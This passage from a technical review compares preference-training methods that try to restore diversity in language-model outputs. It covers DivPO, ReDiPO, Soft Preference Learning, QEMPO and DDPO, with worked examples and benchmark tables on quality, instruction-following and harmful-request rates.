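- **A model as judge.** Llama 3.1 405B reads the group and picks the most unique and the least unique response.

The probability criterion is roughly the reverse of typicality bias. Typicality bias raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, and an equally strong preference for improbable text raises them to the power 1 − α/β. If α is half of β, three equally good ideas with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 42%, 32% and 26% likely. If α equals β, they become equally likely, which is what Lanchantin and colleagues want. DivPO's pairs don't follow this formula exactly, because it picks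 extremes from two groups and has no α to set. The formula also rewards improbable wording as much as an improbable plot.

### From personas to paragraphs

The largest gains come from the narrowest task, in which Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for a random persona with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in JSON, a structured data format. Before this training, the model gave more than 10% of its personas the name Astrid. Every valid answer earned a reward of 1, so the high and low groups both contained all the valid answers, and two valid personas in a pair differed only in how common they were. The researchers also included some pairs of one valid and one invalid answer to keep the model using the correct format.

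They then drew 10,000 personas from each model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid answers. With online training, which selects new pairs from the model's current output at every step, DPO scored 8.5% on average and DivPO with the word-frequency criterion scored 54.1%. The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference between these figures in percentage points, and the score increased more than sixfold. With offline training, which uses pairs selected once at the start, DPO scored 20.4% and DivPO scored 45% to 46%.

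The untrained Llama model scored 24.1%, but only 45.5% of its answers were valid, and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. It gave about 1,100 different values per attribute, while offline DPO gave about 2,000. Offline DPO's lower score of 20.4% therefore isn't good evidence that it reduced diversity. DivPO's gain holds by either measure, since its best version gave about 5,400 different values. However, the researchers trained and tested on the same single prompt, so the experiment only shows that DivPO can diversify answers to a prompt used in training.

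The second task asks for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on 5,000 titles, with 100 responses to each, and tested on 1,000 others. The table shows how many different words appear in 16 lists for one title, out of 80 in total. ArmoRM, the reward model used in training, also supplied the quality score and the win rate. The DivPO rows use the probability criterion.

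| Model | Different words | Quality score | Wins against untrained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 47.8 | 0.118 | |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.176 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 34.3 | 0.172 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 54.3 | 0.165 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 64.6 | 0.158 | 54% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 72.1 | 0.145 | 40% |

With ρ at 0.3, the lists contain 74.6% more different words than DPO's, and the quality score is 6.4% lower by the paper's calculation. The win rate falls more, from 84% to 68%. With ρ at 0.1, the win rate equals DPO's, but the lists contain only about 10% more different words. The untrained model's quality score is low partly because any list that didn't have exactly five words scored zero.

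The probability criterion raised the number of different words the most, by up to 35% over untrained Llama, compared with at most 16% for word frequency and 2% for the judge. These figures include only settings that still won more than half of their comparisons with untrained Llama. The test counts different words, so it favours a criterion that selects unusual ones.

For full stories, the researchers had the untrained Llama write a one-paragraph story from each keyword list. With lists from the DivPO model trained at ρ = 0.3, 16 stories contained 814 different words, compared with 708 with lists from the DPO model and 766 with lists from Llama itself. That is 15% more than DPO and 6% more than no training, with a quality score about 2% lower than DPO's. No DivPO model wrote the stories, so the experiment shows that more varied keywords lead to somewhat more varied wording, which a writer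 could also get by supplying the keywords.

Lanchantin and colleagues also trained Llama on 10,000 real requests to ChatGPT and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests. DPO reduced the number of different words in 32 answers from the untrained model's 1,393 to 995. DivPO with ρ at 0.4 gave 1,455, 46% more than DPO but 4% more than the untrained model. DivPO also kept DPO's gain in quality. After a correction for length, it won 42.3% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 41.3% for DPO and 23.6% for the untrained model. The one-point lead over DPO is smaller than the standard error.

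Answer length affects the counts of different words. DivPO's answers were about 12% longer than DPO's, which raises its count relative to DPO's, but about 19% shorter than the untrained model's, which lowers its count relative to that model's. With smaller values of ρ, the model used fewer different words than it did before training, with 1,181 at ρ = 0.1. On broad prompts, DivPO seems better at avoiding DPO's loss of diversity than at recovering the diversity that earlier training removed.

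### Pairs of equal length

Deshpande and colleagues' version of DivPO chose much shorter stories. They also developed Diverse-NS, which limits the length difference within a pair to five words.

It also gets its candidates differently. The model first writes a five-sentence story that includes three given words. The researchers then tell it that the user didn't like the story and ask for a rewrite with a different plot, different characters, an opening that avoids stock phrases, and exactly the same number of words. This second prompt pushes the model away from its default answer. The first story becomes the rejected response and the second becomes the chosen one.

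Deshpande and colleagues produced 200,000 such pairs from each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B. They kept a pair only if the second story had higher entropy (their measure of diversity) than the first, stayed within the length limit, and had an ArmoRM score higher than the first story's and at least as high as the median first story's. Of these, they took the 3,000 pairs with the largest gain in entropy. The chosen stories were on average only 1.35 words shorter than the rejected ones. Training with DPO took less than two and a half hours on one graphics card.

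After training, stories from both models scored higher on divergent semantic integration, which measures how far apart a text's words are in meaning. Llama's average rose from 0.8515 to 0.8581 and OLMo's from 0.8499 to 0.8563. Both gains were statistically significant, while DivPO's scores did not differ significantly from the untrained models'. The gains are small in absolute terms, but scores span a narrow range, with nine stories in ten between 0.84 and 0.87.

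Length may still explain part of these results, though. Despite the matched pairs, Llama's stories grew from 123 to 139 words and OLMo's from 74 to 84, and this measure favours longer texts. DivPO's stories shrank to 111 and 62 words, which counts against them. Deshpande and colleagues suspect that their training set contained too many long pairs. When they ranked OLMo's stories only against others of the same length, the trained model still did better on most measures of vocabulary, so length doesn't explain all of the improvement.

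The human ratings also favor Diverse-NS, but they measure variety within a single story. Four people, two of them involved in the study, read one story from each of two models and picked the one with more varied vocabulary, sentences and ideas. They picked Diverse-NS over the untrained model in 50% to 72% of comparisons and over DivPO in 52% to 73%, with some ties.

The persona task is a better test of diversity across responses, because Deshpande and colleagues trained only on stories. In 100 personas from Llama, the number of different first names rose from 65 to 69, cities from 33 to 42 and occupations from 41 to 49. For OLMo, occupations rose from 52 to 61, but cities fell from 31 to 27. So some of the gain in diversity carries over to a task the models weren't trained on, at least for Llama.

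Training can also replace a model's old repeated patterns with new ones. The paper prints two stories that trained models wrote for different prompts. In one, villagers sing a magical melody under a full moon, and in the other, friends find a frozen river that sings an ancient melody in the moonlight. Only the first prompt asked for singing. Two stories are weak evidence, but a method that compares each new story only with the one it replaces can't detect a theme that recurs across the new stories.

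### Bringing back the base model's answers

DivPO can choose only among the responses it samples. If post-training has made the octopus story so rare that it doesn't appear in 32 samples, no rule for choosing pairs can favour it. ReDiPO, introduced in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026), therefore adds candidates from the base model, which still produces many of the missing answers.

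Base-model text makes poor training data as it stands, because it may ignore the request, wander off or contain unsafe material. ReDiPO handles this in several steps:

1. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from the base model and 16 from the instruct model.
2. Have the instruct model rewrite each base-model response in its own style, while keeping the topic, answer, stance and facts.
3. Remove responses that a judge model labels unsafe.
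4. Remove responses whose reward falls below 85% of the instruct model's average for that prompt. Drop the prompt if fewer than ten responses remain, or fewer than two from the base model.
5. Compute each response's marginal diversity (its distance from the nearest other response) among those that remain.
6. Pair responses whose rewards differ by at most ε, and choose the one with the higher marginal diversity.
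7. Keep the quarter of each prompt's pairs with the largest gap in marginal diversity, with a limit on how often one response can appear, and train the instruct model on them with DPO.

In the sea example, the first shipwreck story and the octopus story have similar rewards. The second shipwreck story is nearly a copy of the first, so the first has low marginal diversity, while the octopus story has high marginal diversity. ReDiPO can therefore choose the octopus story and reject the first shipwreck story. DivPO can't form this pair with ρ at 0.3 because both stories are in the high-reward group.

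Responses matched on reward can still differ substantially in quality. Samuel and colleagues set ε, the largest permitted gap in reward, to 6 after looking at the spread of actual scores from the reward model, which have no fixed limits. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, raters would prefer a response that trails by 6 only about once in 400 comparisons. The filter in step 4 reduces this problem by removing the weakest candidates beforehand.

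One researcher checked the rewriting by reading 30 examples per model. The rewrite kept the original topic fully or partly in 26 cases for Llama, 28 for OLMo and 21 for Qwen. Qwen's failures were largely due to empty or incoherent base-model outputs, so the instruct model had nothing to rewrite.

Samuel and colleagues trained three models on about 5,500 prompts for brainstorming, creative writing and open questions. For Llama, the filters removed nearly two-thirds of the prompts and left about 16,000 pairs, compared with 31,000 for Qwen. The researchers then tested each model on NoveltyBench's 100 hand-written prompts. The table gives the number of distinct answers among ten.

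| | Qwen3 4B | OLMo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.78 | 8.17 | 8.79 |
| Instruct model | 2.56 | 5.57 | 5.16 |
| Instruct model, prompted to be original | 3.75 | 6.34 | 5.21 |
| After DPO | 2.56 | 5.17 | 3.67 |
| After DivPO | 2.57 | 5.23 | 4.97 |
| After ReDiPO | 6.00 | 7.43 | 7.42 |
| Gain of ReDiPO over the instruct model | 134% | 33% | 44% |

ReDiPO recovers between 55% and 72% of the diversity gap between the instruct model and its base model. These effects are large compared with the uncertainty of about half a distinct answer either way. Longer answers can't explain the gain in every model, since Llama's answers averaged 131 words before training and 132 after, but the other two models' answers grew by about a quarter.

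When prompted ten times to name a combat sport, Llama's instruct model answered "boxing" eight times. It gave that answer all ten times after ordinary DPO but only four times after ReDiPO, when its other answers were wrestling, karate, judo and Brazilian jiu-jitsu.

A more creative prompt is to invent a monster for a game about a child who falls into an underground world. Qwen's instruct model kept producing translucent spirits of lost children, with names such as Hollow Glimmer and Glimmerwraith. ReDiPO's ten monsters include a stone spider and an obsidian sentinel, and the paper counts all ten as distinct, although seven still have "Glimmer" or "Gloom" in their names. It counts eight of DPO's ten monsters as distinct, even though it describes them all as repeats of the child-spirit idea. The distinct count can overstate variety in creative answers, so ReDiPO's gain over DPO on this prompt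 is probably larger than a rise from 8 to 10 suggests.

### What ReDiPO costs

The clearest drop was on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, such as writing a minimum number of sentences. Llama satisfied all the instructions in a request 74.3% of the time before training and 68.4% after ReDiPO. The 95% intervals overlap, so the true loss could be small. DPO and DivPO did worse, at 64.5% and 60.4%, which suggests that part of the loss comes from further preference training in this setup rather than from training for diversity. Qwen's score hardly changed, and OLMo's rose by two points.

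On MT-Bench, where a model judge scores conversations from 1 to 10, Qwen's score fell from 7.45 to 7.04, while the other two models' scores rose slightly. All three models complied with fewer harmful requests after training, though the changes are within the margin of error. In a separate comparison, DDPO, which changes the loss instead of the pairs, gave more distinct answers than ReDiPO. However, it did much worse on following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

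Samuel and colleagues tested the method on OLMo by removing one part at a time. With randomly selected pairs, the model gave 5.76 distinct answers, barely more than the 5.57 it started with. Including the base model's answers in the training data therefore does almost nothing on its own, and the gain depends on which response in each pair is labelled as chosen. Without the rewriting step, the model gave 6.64 distinct answers, so raw base-model text provides more than half of the gain.

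The other two ablations had less effect. The model gave 7.21 distinct answers without the quality filter and 7.18 without the limit on the reward gap. Samuel and colleagues conclude that these parts protect quality, because benchmark scores fell slightly without them, but the drops are too small to support this firmly. The MT-Bench score was 6.89 without the reward limit, while the full method scored 7.05 in the ablation table and 6.96 in the main results, with a margin of error of about 0.35 either way.

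A separate sweep of settings suggests that researchers could match rewards more tightly with little loss of diversity. With ε at 1 and half of the pairs kept, OLMo gave 7.17 distinct answers and scored 7.08 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.43 and 6.96 in the looser main setting. With ε at 1 and only a tenth of the pairs kept, the number of distinct answers fell to 6.30, so tight matching seems to need more pairs.

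All of these tests used fairly short answers from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't directly show more variety in long fiction.

### Why the results for DivPO differ

Lanchantin and colleagues reported gains of 45.6% and 74.6% for DivPO over DPO. In Samuel and colleagues' rerun, DivPO changed the number of distinct answers by 0%, −6% and −4% relative to the instruct models. Much of the contrast comes from the different baselines. Compared with DPO, Samuel and colleagues also found DivPO well ahead on Llama, with 4.97 distinct answers to 3.67, but almost no better on the other two models. And when Lanchantin and colleagues compared DivPO with the untrained model on general requests, they found only 4% more distinct words.

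The breadth of the prompts probably explains part of the remaining difference. Lanchantin and colleagues' biggest gains came from a single persona prompt and a single keyword template, and a model can learn to vary its answers to one kind of prompt without learning to do so for prompts in general. But ReDiPO's gains show that training on a broad range of prompts can also work.

The probability criterion also works better for short answers than long ones. An improbable persona has to contain an unusual name, city or occupation, but an improbable paragraph may just state the usual idea in unusual words. After the DivPO rerun, Llama still answered boxing eight times in ten, with small changes in wording such as "Boxing is a style of combat sport". These changes can raise a count of different words, but NoveltyBench should treat the answers as equivalent. Marginal diversity compares the meaning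 of whole responses, so it is less likely to reward rephrasing.

The rejected response may matter as much as the chosen one. In the persona task, every valid answer had the same reward, so DivPO could reject the most common good answers, and its gain was largest there. With graded rewards, it normally rejects common poor answers, not the most common good one. ReDiPO rejects good but redundant answers on every kind of prompt. No experiment has isolated the effect of rejecting good answers, but it would explain the pattern of results.

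Samuel and colleagues emphasize where the candidate responses come from. Lanchantin and colleagues designed DivPO to draw every response from the model being trained. Qwen's instruct model gives only 2.56 distinct answers in ten, so DivPO may have few alternatives to choose from. The narrow source can't be the whole explanation, though, because DivPO worked for personas with candidates from the same kind of model, and Deshpande and colleagues got more varied stories from instruct models by prompting them a second time.

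Both reruns also trained only small adapters, extra matrices added to the attention layers while the original weights stay fixed. Lanchantin and colleagues appear to have trained the full model. Adapters limit how much training can change a model, but ReDiPO and Diverse-NS also used adapters and still made gains. Full training might still help DivPO if its pairs give a weaker signal.

The missing experiment would apply ReDiPO's selection rule to candidates from the instruct model alone. If the rule still produced large gains, developers could skip the base model and the rewriting, and DivPO's weak results would more likely come from how it forms its pairs. If the gains disappeared, the base model's answers would be essential, so developers would need access to a base model, which many companies don't release.

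## Can the training loss be made to favour rare good answers?

Developers without a base model to sample from can still change the training objective. The simplest change is to raise β, the strength of the KL penalty.

Suppose the reference model can write only three texts about the sea. It writes a shipwreck story 60% of the time, the story of the octopus auditing lighthouses 10%, and an incoherent treasure hunt 30%. The reward model gives the first two a score of 1.0 and the treasure hunt 0.5.

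With β at 0.1, the best possible model writes the shipwreck story 85% of the time, the octopus story 14% and the treasure hunt 0.3%. Raising β to 0.5 changes these figures to 74%, 12% and 14%. The octopus story becomes slightly rarer because a higher β moves the whole distribution back towards the reference model's, which has three treasure hunts for every octopus story.

A higher β helps good answers that score a little lower. In the first worked example, the third idea fell from 20% to 3% with β at 0.1, but would fall only to 14% with β at 0.5. But the penalty doesn't depend on quality, so a β high enough to bring back answers that scored lower over mild differences in taste also makes incoherent text more likely.

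β is also awkward to tune. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that DPO losses are not comparable across values of β. When β is small, the loss stays close to its starting value even if the model has moved far from the reference model. Developers therefore can't choose β by the lowest loss, or use the loss to tell that one run has moved several times farther from the reference model than another.

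### Other ways to measure distance from the reference model

The usual penalty, the reverse KL divergence, is averaged over the trained model's own responses. If the model stops writing octopus stories, they drop out of the average, and their absence adds little to the penalty. The forward KL divergence averages log(p_ref/p) over the reference model's responses, so it grows without limit as the trained model's probability of producing any one of those responses approaches zero.

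Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, made DPO work with a whole family of such measures, the f-divergences. The training objective becomes

average reward − β × D_f(p, p_ref)

where D_f is the average of f(p(y)/p_ref(y)) over the reference model's responses, and the choice of f sets the divergence. The loss for a pair, with c chosen and d rejected, is

L = −log σ( β f′(p(c)/p_ref(c)) − β f′(p(d)/p_ref(d)) )

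Here f′ is the derivative of f. For reverse KL, f′(u) is log u + 1, which gives ordinary DPO, and for forward KL it is −1/u. The normalising constant Z doesn't obviously cancel for divergences other than reverse KL. Wang and colleagues proved that it does cancel if f′ is undefined at zero, because the optimal model then gives every response nonzero probability and the remaining constant is the same for both responses in a pair.

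They tested the losses on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using Anthropic's dataset of rated assistant conversations. With reverse KL, the model ranked held-out pairs as the raters did 67.2% of the time, and its responses had an entropy of 12.25. Forward KL raised entropy to 13.01, but accuracy fell to 54.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two, kept accuracy at 66.8% but raised entropy only to 12.31. None of the three losses combined high accuracy with a large rise in entropy.

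Changing the divergence is unlikely to help rare good answers much, because in the best possible model p(y)/p_ref(y) depends only on the reward, whichever of these divergences the developer picks. Two equally good stories therefore keep the reference model's proportions, and the shipwreck stays six times as common as the octopus. Forward KL with β at 0.1 would give the shipwreck 81%, the octopus 14% and the treasure hunt 5%, so it would mainly bring back the treasure hunt.

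Later work on reasoning models also found difficulties with forward KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better for mathematics, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. Forward KL also requires samples from an ideal distribution, which the model can't sample from in reinforcement learning. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) works around this by matching the model to a target distribution within each group of sampled responses. This method can protect only answers that the model still produces.

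### Separating entropy from the pull of the reference

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) traces the problem to β, which controls both how strongly the trained model is pulled towards the reference model and how sharply it concentrates on whatever scores best. If two answers were equally likely at the start and 80% of raters prefer one of them, a model trained with β at 0.1 produces the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

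Their method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL divergence into its two parts. One is the entropy H(p), the average of −log p(y) over the model's responses, which is high when the output is spread out. The other is the cross-entropy H(p, p_ref), the average of −log p_ref(y) over the same responses, which is high when the model writes things the reference model rarely would. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy. With separate weights, the objective is

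average reward + τ × H(p) − β × H(p, p_ref)

and the loss for a pair is

L = −log σ( τ log(p(c)/p(d)) − β log(p_ref(c)/p_ref(d)) )

If τ equals β, this is ordinary DPO. The best possible model is

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(β/τ) × exp(r(y)/τ)

which is the DPO model's distribution raised to the power β/τ. The ratio τ/β therefore acts as a temperature. Ordinary sampling temperature flattens the choice of each token separately, and one improbable token can derail everything after it. The temperature in Soft Preference Learning applies to whole responses, so their order by probability stays the same.

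When τ is larger than β, this objective narrows the gap between common and rare answers of equal merit, which no f-divergence in Wang and colleagues' family does. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) proves the same property for coding agents, where the rarer of two correct answers with equal reward gets the larger relative boost. The objective could also offset typicality bias, the tendency of raters to favour familiar text. In the earlier example, with a bias of 0.2 and β at 0.1, setting τ to 0.3 would cancel the bias exactly, but it would also cut the influence of real quality differences to a third.

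Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct on Anthropic's conversations and drew 16 responses to each of 500 held-out prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures, and Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised sampling temperature on all nine pairs. On six, it also beat DPO combined with sampling rules that discard the least probable tokens. In their example, two DPO stories about a doctor both have a main character called Dr. Amelia, and at a sampling temperature of 1.4 one story turns into fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning with τ/β at 2 produces readable stories about a Dr. Alanna and a Dr. Emma Hughes.

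Quality still falls as τ rises, although the output never became mostly nonsense, even at τ/β = 11. Slocum and colleagues suggest noisy ratings may be one cause. Raters disagreed on 37% of the pairs in this dataset, often at random, and a sharper model in effect takes a majority vote, which reduces the influence of that noise.

### Maximising entropy above a quality floor

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, turn the problem around. They look for the model with the highest entropy among all those whose average reward is at least as high as the standard method would reach:

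maximise H(p), subject to average reward ≥ R

The solution is p(y) ∝ exp(λ r(y)), where λ is as large as the quality floor R requires. The reference model no longer appears in the formula, so equally good answers are equally likely. Since the standard model meets the floor, the solution can't have less entropy than that model. A second version, QEMPO-KL, also limits the KL divergence, so the reference model still has some influence.

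The table applies all of these objectives to the three sea stories.

| | Shipwreck | Octopus | Incoherent treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Standard penalty, β = 0.1 | 85% | 14% | 0.3% |
| Standard penalty, β = 0.5 | 74% | 12% | 14% |
| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Soft Preference Learning, β = 0.1, τ = 0.2 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Maximum entropy above a quality floor | 50% | 50% | 0.3% |

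The last row looks ideal only because the example has three texts. A real model can write any string of tokens, and incoherent strings vastly outnumber stories. Without a reference model in the formula, the reward alone has to rule out all the incoherent strings, even though the reward model was trained only on readable text.

Pan and colleagues trained four instruct models on UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs for chat assistants, and tested them on MT-Bench. Diversity in the table is their average of lexical, semantic and syntactic scores. GPT-4o scored quality from 1 to 10. These are the two larger models:

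| | Qwen2.5 7B: diversity | Quality | Llama 3.1 8B: diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 37.3 | 7.78 | 39.5 | 7.67 |
| Standard preference training | 37.0 | 7.90 | 38.0 | 7.80 |
| Soft Preference Learning | 40.8 | 7.82 | 37.2 | 6.71 |
| Quality floor (QEMPO) | 38.7 | 7.92 | 39.2 | 7.84 |
| Quality floor and KL limit (QEMPO-KL) | 38.3 | 7.96 | 39.7 | 7.31 |

QEMPO produced more diverse output than standard training on all four models, by 1.2 to 2.5 points, with no loss of quality. On Llama 3.1 8B, this only brought diversity back to about the level of the original instruct model. Soft Preference Learning did best for diversity on Qwen 7B and worst on Llama 8B, where quality also dropped by almost a point.

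Pan and colleagues' explanation for this instability, the separate treatment of entropy and cross-entropy, can't be right, because the pair loss for QEMPO-KL is Soft Preference Learning's formula with different symbols. In Slocum and colleagues' notation, QEMPO-KL uses τ = 0.014 and β = 0.01, and QEMPO is the same loss with τ = 0.004 and β = 0. The differences between the three rows must come from the settings and from chance in training, so the table is better evidence that this kind of loss needs careful tuning than that one version is superior.

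All of these objectives rely on the reward model to separate good answers from bad, then spread probability without regard to which rare answers are worth having. Pan and colleagues had this problem when using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Entropy rose too far and the reward dropped sharply, because a model that gets a problem wrong can still improve its objective by becoming more random. They fixed this by rewarding entropy only where the answers were correct. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) deals with agents that act in several steps, where outcome labels similarly show which of the different routes succeeded, but stories have no such labels.

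### Weighting each pair by the chosen story's deviation

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, use the readers' choice as the label. If a story won its comparison and is also unlike the other stories for its prompt, their method counts that pair more heavily. They measure the difference by deviation, the story's mean distance from the others. Their diversified version of DPO, called DDPO, has the loss

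L = −δ_c × log σ( β log(p(c)/p_ref(c)) − β log(p(d)/p_ref(d)) )

where δ_c is the deviation of the chosen response. In the earlier set of four responses, the outlier D had a deviation of 0.7 and each near-copy 0.3. If D wins a comparison, the pair counts 2.3 times as much as one that a near-copy wins. A rare story that loses gets no such help, whereas an entropy term raises rare answers of every kind. *SP^2DPO* (2026) proves that weights of this sort are not equivalent to giving each pair its own β.

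The weights can in principle have a large effect. Suppose readers compare the octopus story with the shipwreck story many times and split evenly. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the model learns as if 70% of them had preferred the octopus story. At β = 0.1, fitting that preference exactly would multiply the octopus story's odds by about 4,800. The effect in actual training is far smaller, because Chung and colleagues tried to use each story in only one pair.

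They also rescale the deviations for each prompt so that the smallest becomes 0 and the total equals the number of responses. In the set of four, this gives D a weight of 4 and each near-copy a weight of 0, so the model learns nothing from pairs in which a near-copy is the preferred story. When a prompt has only two stories, they have the same deviation and each gets a weight of 1, so the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. This applies to at least half of the prompts in the training data.

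Chung and colleagues applied the same idea to ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which starts from the base model and needs no reference model. Their version, DORPO, has the loss

L = −δ_c × [ log p(c) + λ log σ( log(odds(c)/odds(d)) ) ]

where odds(y) is p(y)/(1 − p(y)) and λ, here 0.25, balances the two terms. The first term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen story, so DORPO also gives unusual stories more weight in the step where the model learns by imitation.

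Deviation can miss repetition when similar stories form clusters. If a prompt has three near-identical stories about a shipwreck and three near-identical stories about an octopus, all six have the same deviation, and DDPO treats them exactly as DPO would. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) makes the related criticism that a measure built only from pairwise distances can lead to degenerate solutions.

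### What the weights add on Reddit stories

The training data came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post prompts and others reply with stories. The training set has 95,805 prompts and 421,330 stories, averaging about 500 words each. Chung and colleagues first paired stories that were at least five upvotes apart and treated the one with more upvotes as the chosen story. Upvotes are a noisy measure of quality because a good story gets few of them if few people see it.

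They trained adapters for the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, then sampled four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. A reward model that predicts upvotes scored quality, and its ranking of stories correlated with the actual votes at 0.51. One encoder measured semantic distance, and another measured distance in style, meaning how likely it is that different people wrote the texts.

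The leading models of the time (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) scored high on quality and low on diversity. The human stories were far more diverse but scored lower on quality. The best DDPO model was a Llama trained with semantic and style deviation combined. Its quality was close to GPT-4o's, and its semantic diversity was close to the human stories', though its style diversity was slightly lower than theirs. DORPO also increased diversity over ORPO with little loss of quality. Two DDPO models, Llama with semantic weights alone and Mistral with style weights alone, lost some quality compared with DPO.

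Much of the advantage in diversity over the leading models appeared without any weighting. Models that Chung and colleagues trained on the same stories with plain DPO or ORPO were already more diverse than GPT-4o, even when the researchers showed GPT-4o its earlier stories and asked for something different. For a prompt about a trembling new king, GPT-4o kept writing about a new ruler or manager with self-doubt. Plain DPO produced stories about a god who gives up a throne and a king who kills his wife over a prophecy. The DDPO stories ranged more widely, with a bear prince and a child who meets spirits while diving.

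The weights and the diversity scores use the same two encoders, so the automatic scores favour DDPO. Human readers provide a more independent check. Three of the paper's authors, drawn from a group of five, compared each pair of four-story sets without knowing which model wrote them. They judged DDPO's set more diverse in every comparison with GPT-4o's, and thought it contained the best story 68% of the time, compared with 24% for GPT-4o's.

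Readers found DDPO's set more diverse than plain DPO's in 62% of comparisons and less diverse in 26%. The difference in quality, 50% to 34%, was not statistically significant. Readers agreed almost perfectly about diversity when comparing DDPO with GPT-4o (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.95, where 0 is chance), but very little when comparing it with DPO (0.12). They saw summaries, not full stories, so they could judge plots but not prose. The weights therefore seem to add a modest amount of variety beyond what the human stories had already provided.

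### Too few stories per prompt

Chung and colleagues also limited the number of stories per prompt, which let them compare DDPO with DivPO, the method that pairs rare good answers with common poor ones. DDPO was more diverse at every limit, while DivPO was usually only slightly more diverse than DPO. DivPO tended to score a little higher on quality, probably because it selects the best winners and worst losers, whereas DDPO and DPO used random samples. DivPO also must discard stories that DDPO can use.

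With at most four stories per prompt, DDPO's quality dropped. Chung and colleagues suspected the zero weights, since the least unusual story for a prompt always gets one, and one story in four is a large share of the data. They tried two remedies:

- **A minimum weight.** Raising every weight below 0.1 to 0.1 brought quality back to DPO's level but gave up some of the gain in diversity, mainly semantic diversity.
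- **Better winners.** Using the highest-quality stories as the chosen ones raised quality above DPO's. Diversity fell somewhat here too.

Both versions remained more diverse than DPO and DivPO. The first version is the better test of the proposed explanation because it changes only the weights. Better winners would probably have helped plain DPO as well.

### What happens to a chat assistant

These tests only score stories, so a model that does well on them could still have become a worse assistant. Samuel and colleagues checked this with Qwen3 4B. They took 5,500 prompts from DDPO's training data and trained one copy with DDPO on the human stories, and another for the same number of steps with ReDiPO, which pairs equally good responses and favours the less redundant one. The base and instruct models' scores come from their main experiment.

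| | Base model | Instruct model | DDPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers among ten | 8.78 | 2.56 | 6.83 | 5.88 |
| Instructions followed (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.817 | 0.566 | 0.817 |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench) | 5.48 | 7.45 | 5.29 | 7.38 |
| Harmful requests completed | 0.413 | 0.042 | 0.296 | 0.075 |

DDPO's lead in diversity is about one answer in ten, and the 95% intervals nearly overlap. Its losses are much larger. It followed all the instructions in a request 57% of the time, compared with 82% for ReDiPO, and completed about four times as many harmful requests. DDPO closed 69% of the gap in distinct answers between the instruct model and the base model, but it also lost 68% of the instruct model's reduction in harmful completions, and its conversation score fell slightly below the base model's. DDPO seems to have partly undone post-training more than it specifically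 increased variety.

The loss function may have little to do with it, because the two methods also learned from different text. DDPO used forum stories written by people, while ReDiPO used the Qwen models' responses to the same prompts, filtered for safety and quality. An instruct model rarely writes like a Reddit user, so raising the probability of such stories may move it away from its usual behaviour as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar effect in supervised fine-tuning, which can make earlier behaviour less likely as the model learns a new kind of text, more so than reinforcement learning does. DDPO isn't supervised fine-tuning, but it also learns from text that the model didn't write.

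Chung and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because plain DPO on the same kind of stories already gave most of the extra variety and the weights did little harm to quality. However, they did not measure instruction-following or safety, and they started from base models with no assistant training to lose.

One result suggests that unusual text alone doesn't cause the damage. Samuel and colleagues trained OLMo on raw base-model responses without rewriting them in the instruct model's style. The model followed instructions as well as before (0.826 compared with 0.823) and didn't complete more harmful requests than before. However, those responses had passed the safety and quality filters and were mixed with the instruct model's own.

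Samuel and colleagues did not train a model with plain DPO on the human stories, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the deviation weights. If plain DPO did as much damage, little of it would be due to the weights, and developers could try them on filtered, model-written stories instead. Without that test, the comparison is good evidence against training an assistant on forum stories in this way, but weak evidence against weighting by deviation.

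Developers who want to keep using human stories may be able to restore some of the model's lost instruction-following afterwards. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos train a model further on creative writing, which increases diversity, and then add back part of the difference between the instruct model's weights and the base model's. They found that the size of this part matters, because it has to restore instruction-following without removing the added diversity.

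## Does preference data gathered for creativity give a better signal?

The methods so far change how training uses raters' judgments. Developers can also change the question, asking raters which response is more creative instead of which they prefer. Raters asked for a preference judge everything at once, including clarity, length and familiarity, so a tidy shipwreck story may beat a rougher one about an octopus. Developers who ask about creativity are asking raters to reward unfamiliarity, which typicality bias leads them to mark down.

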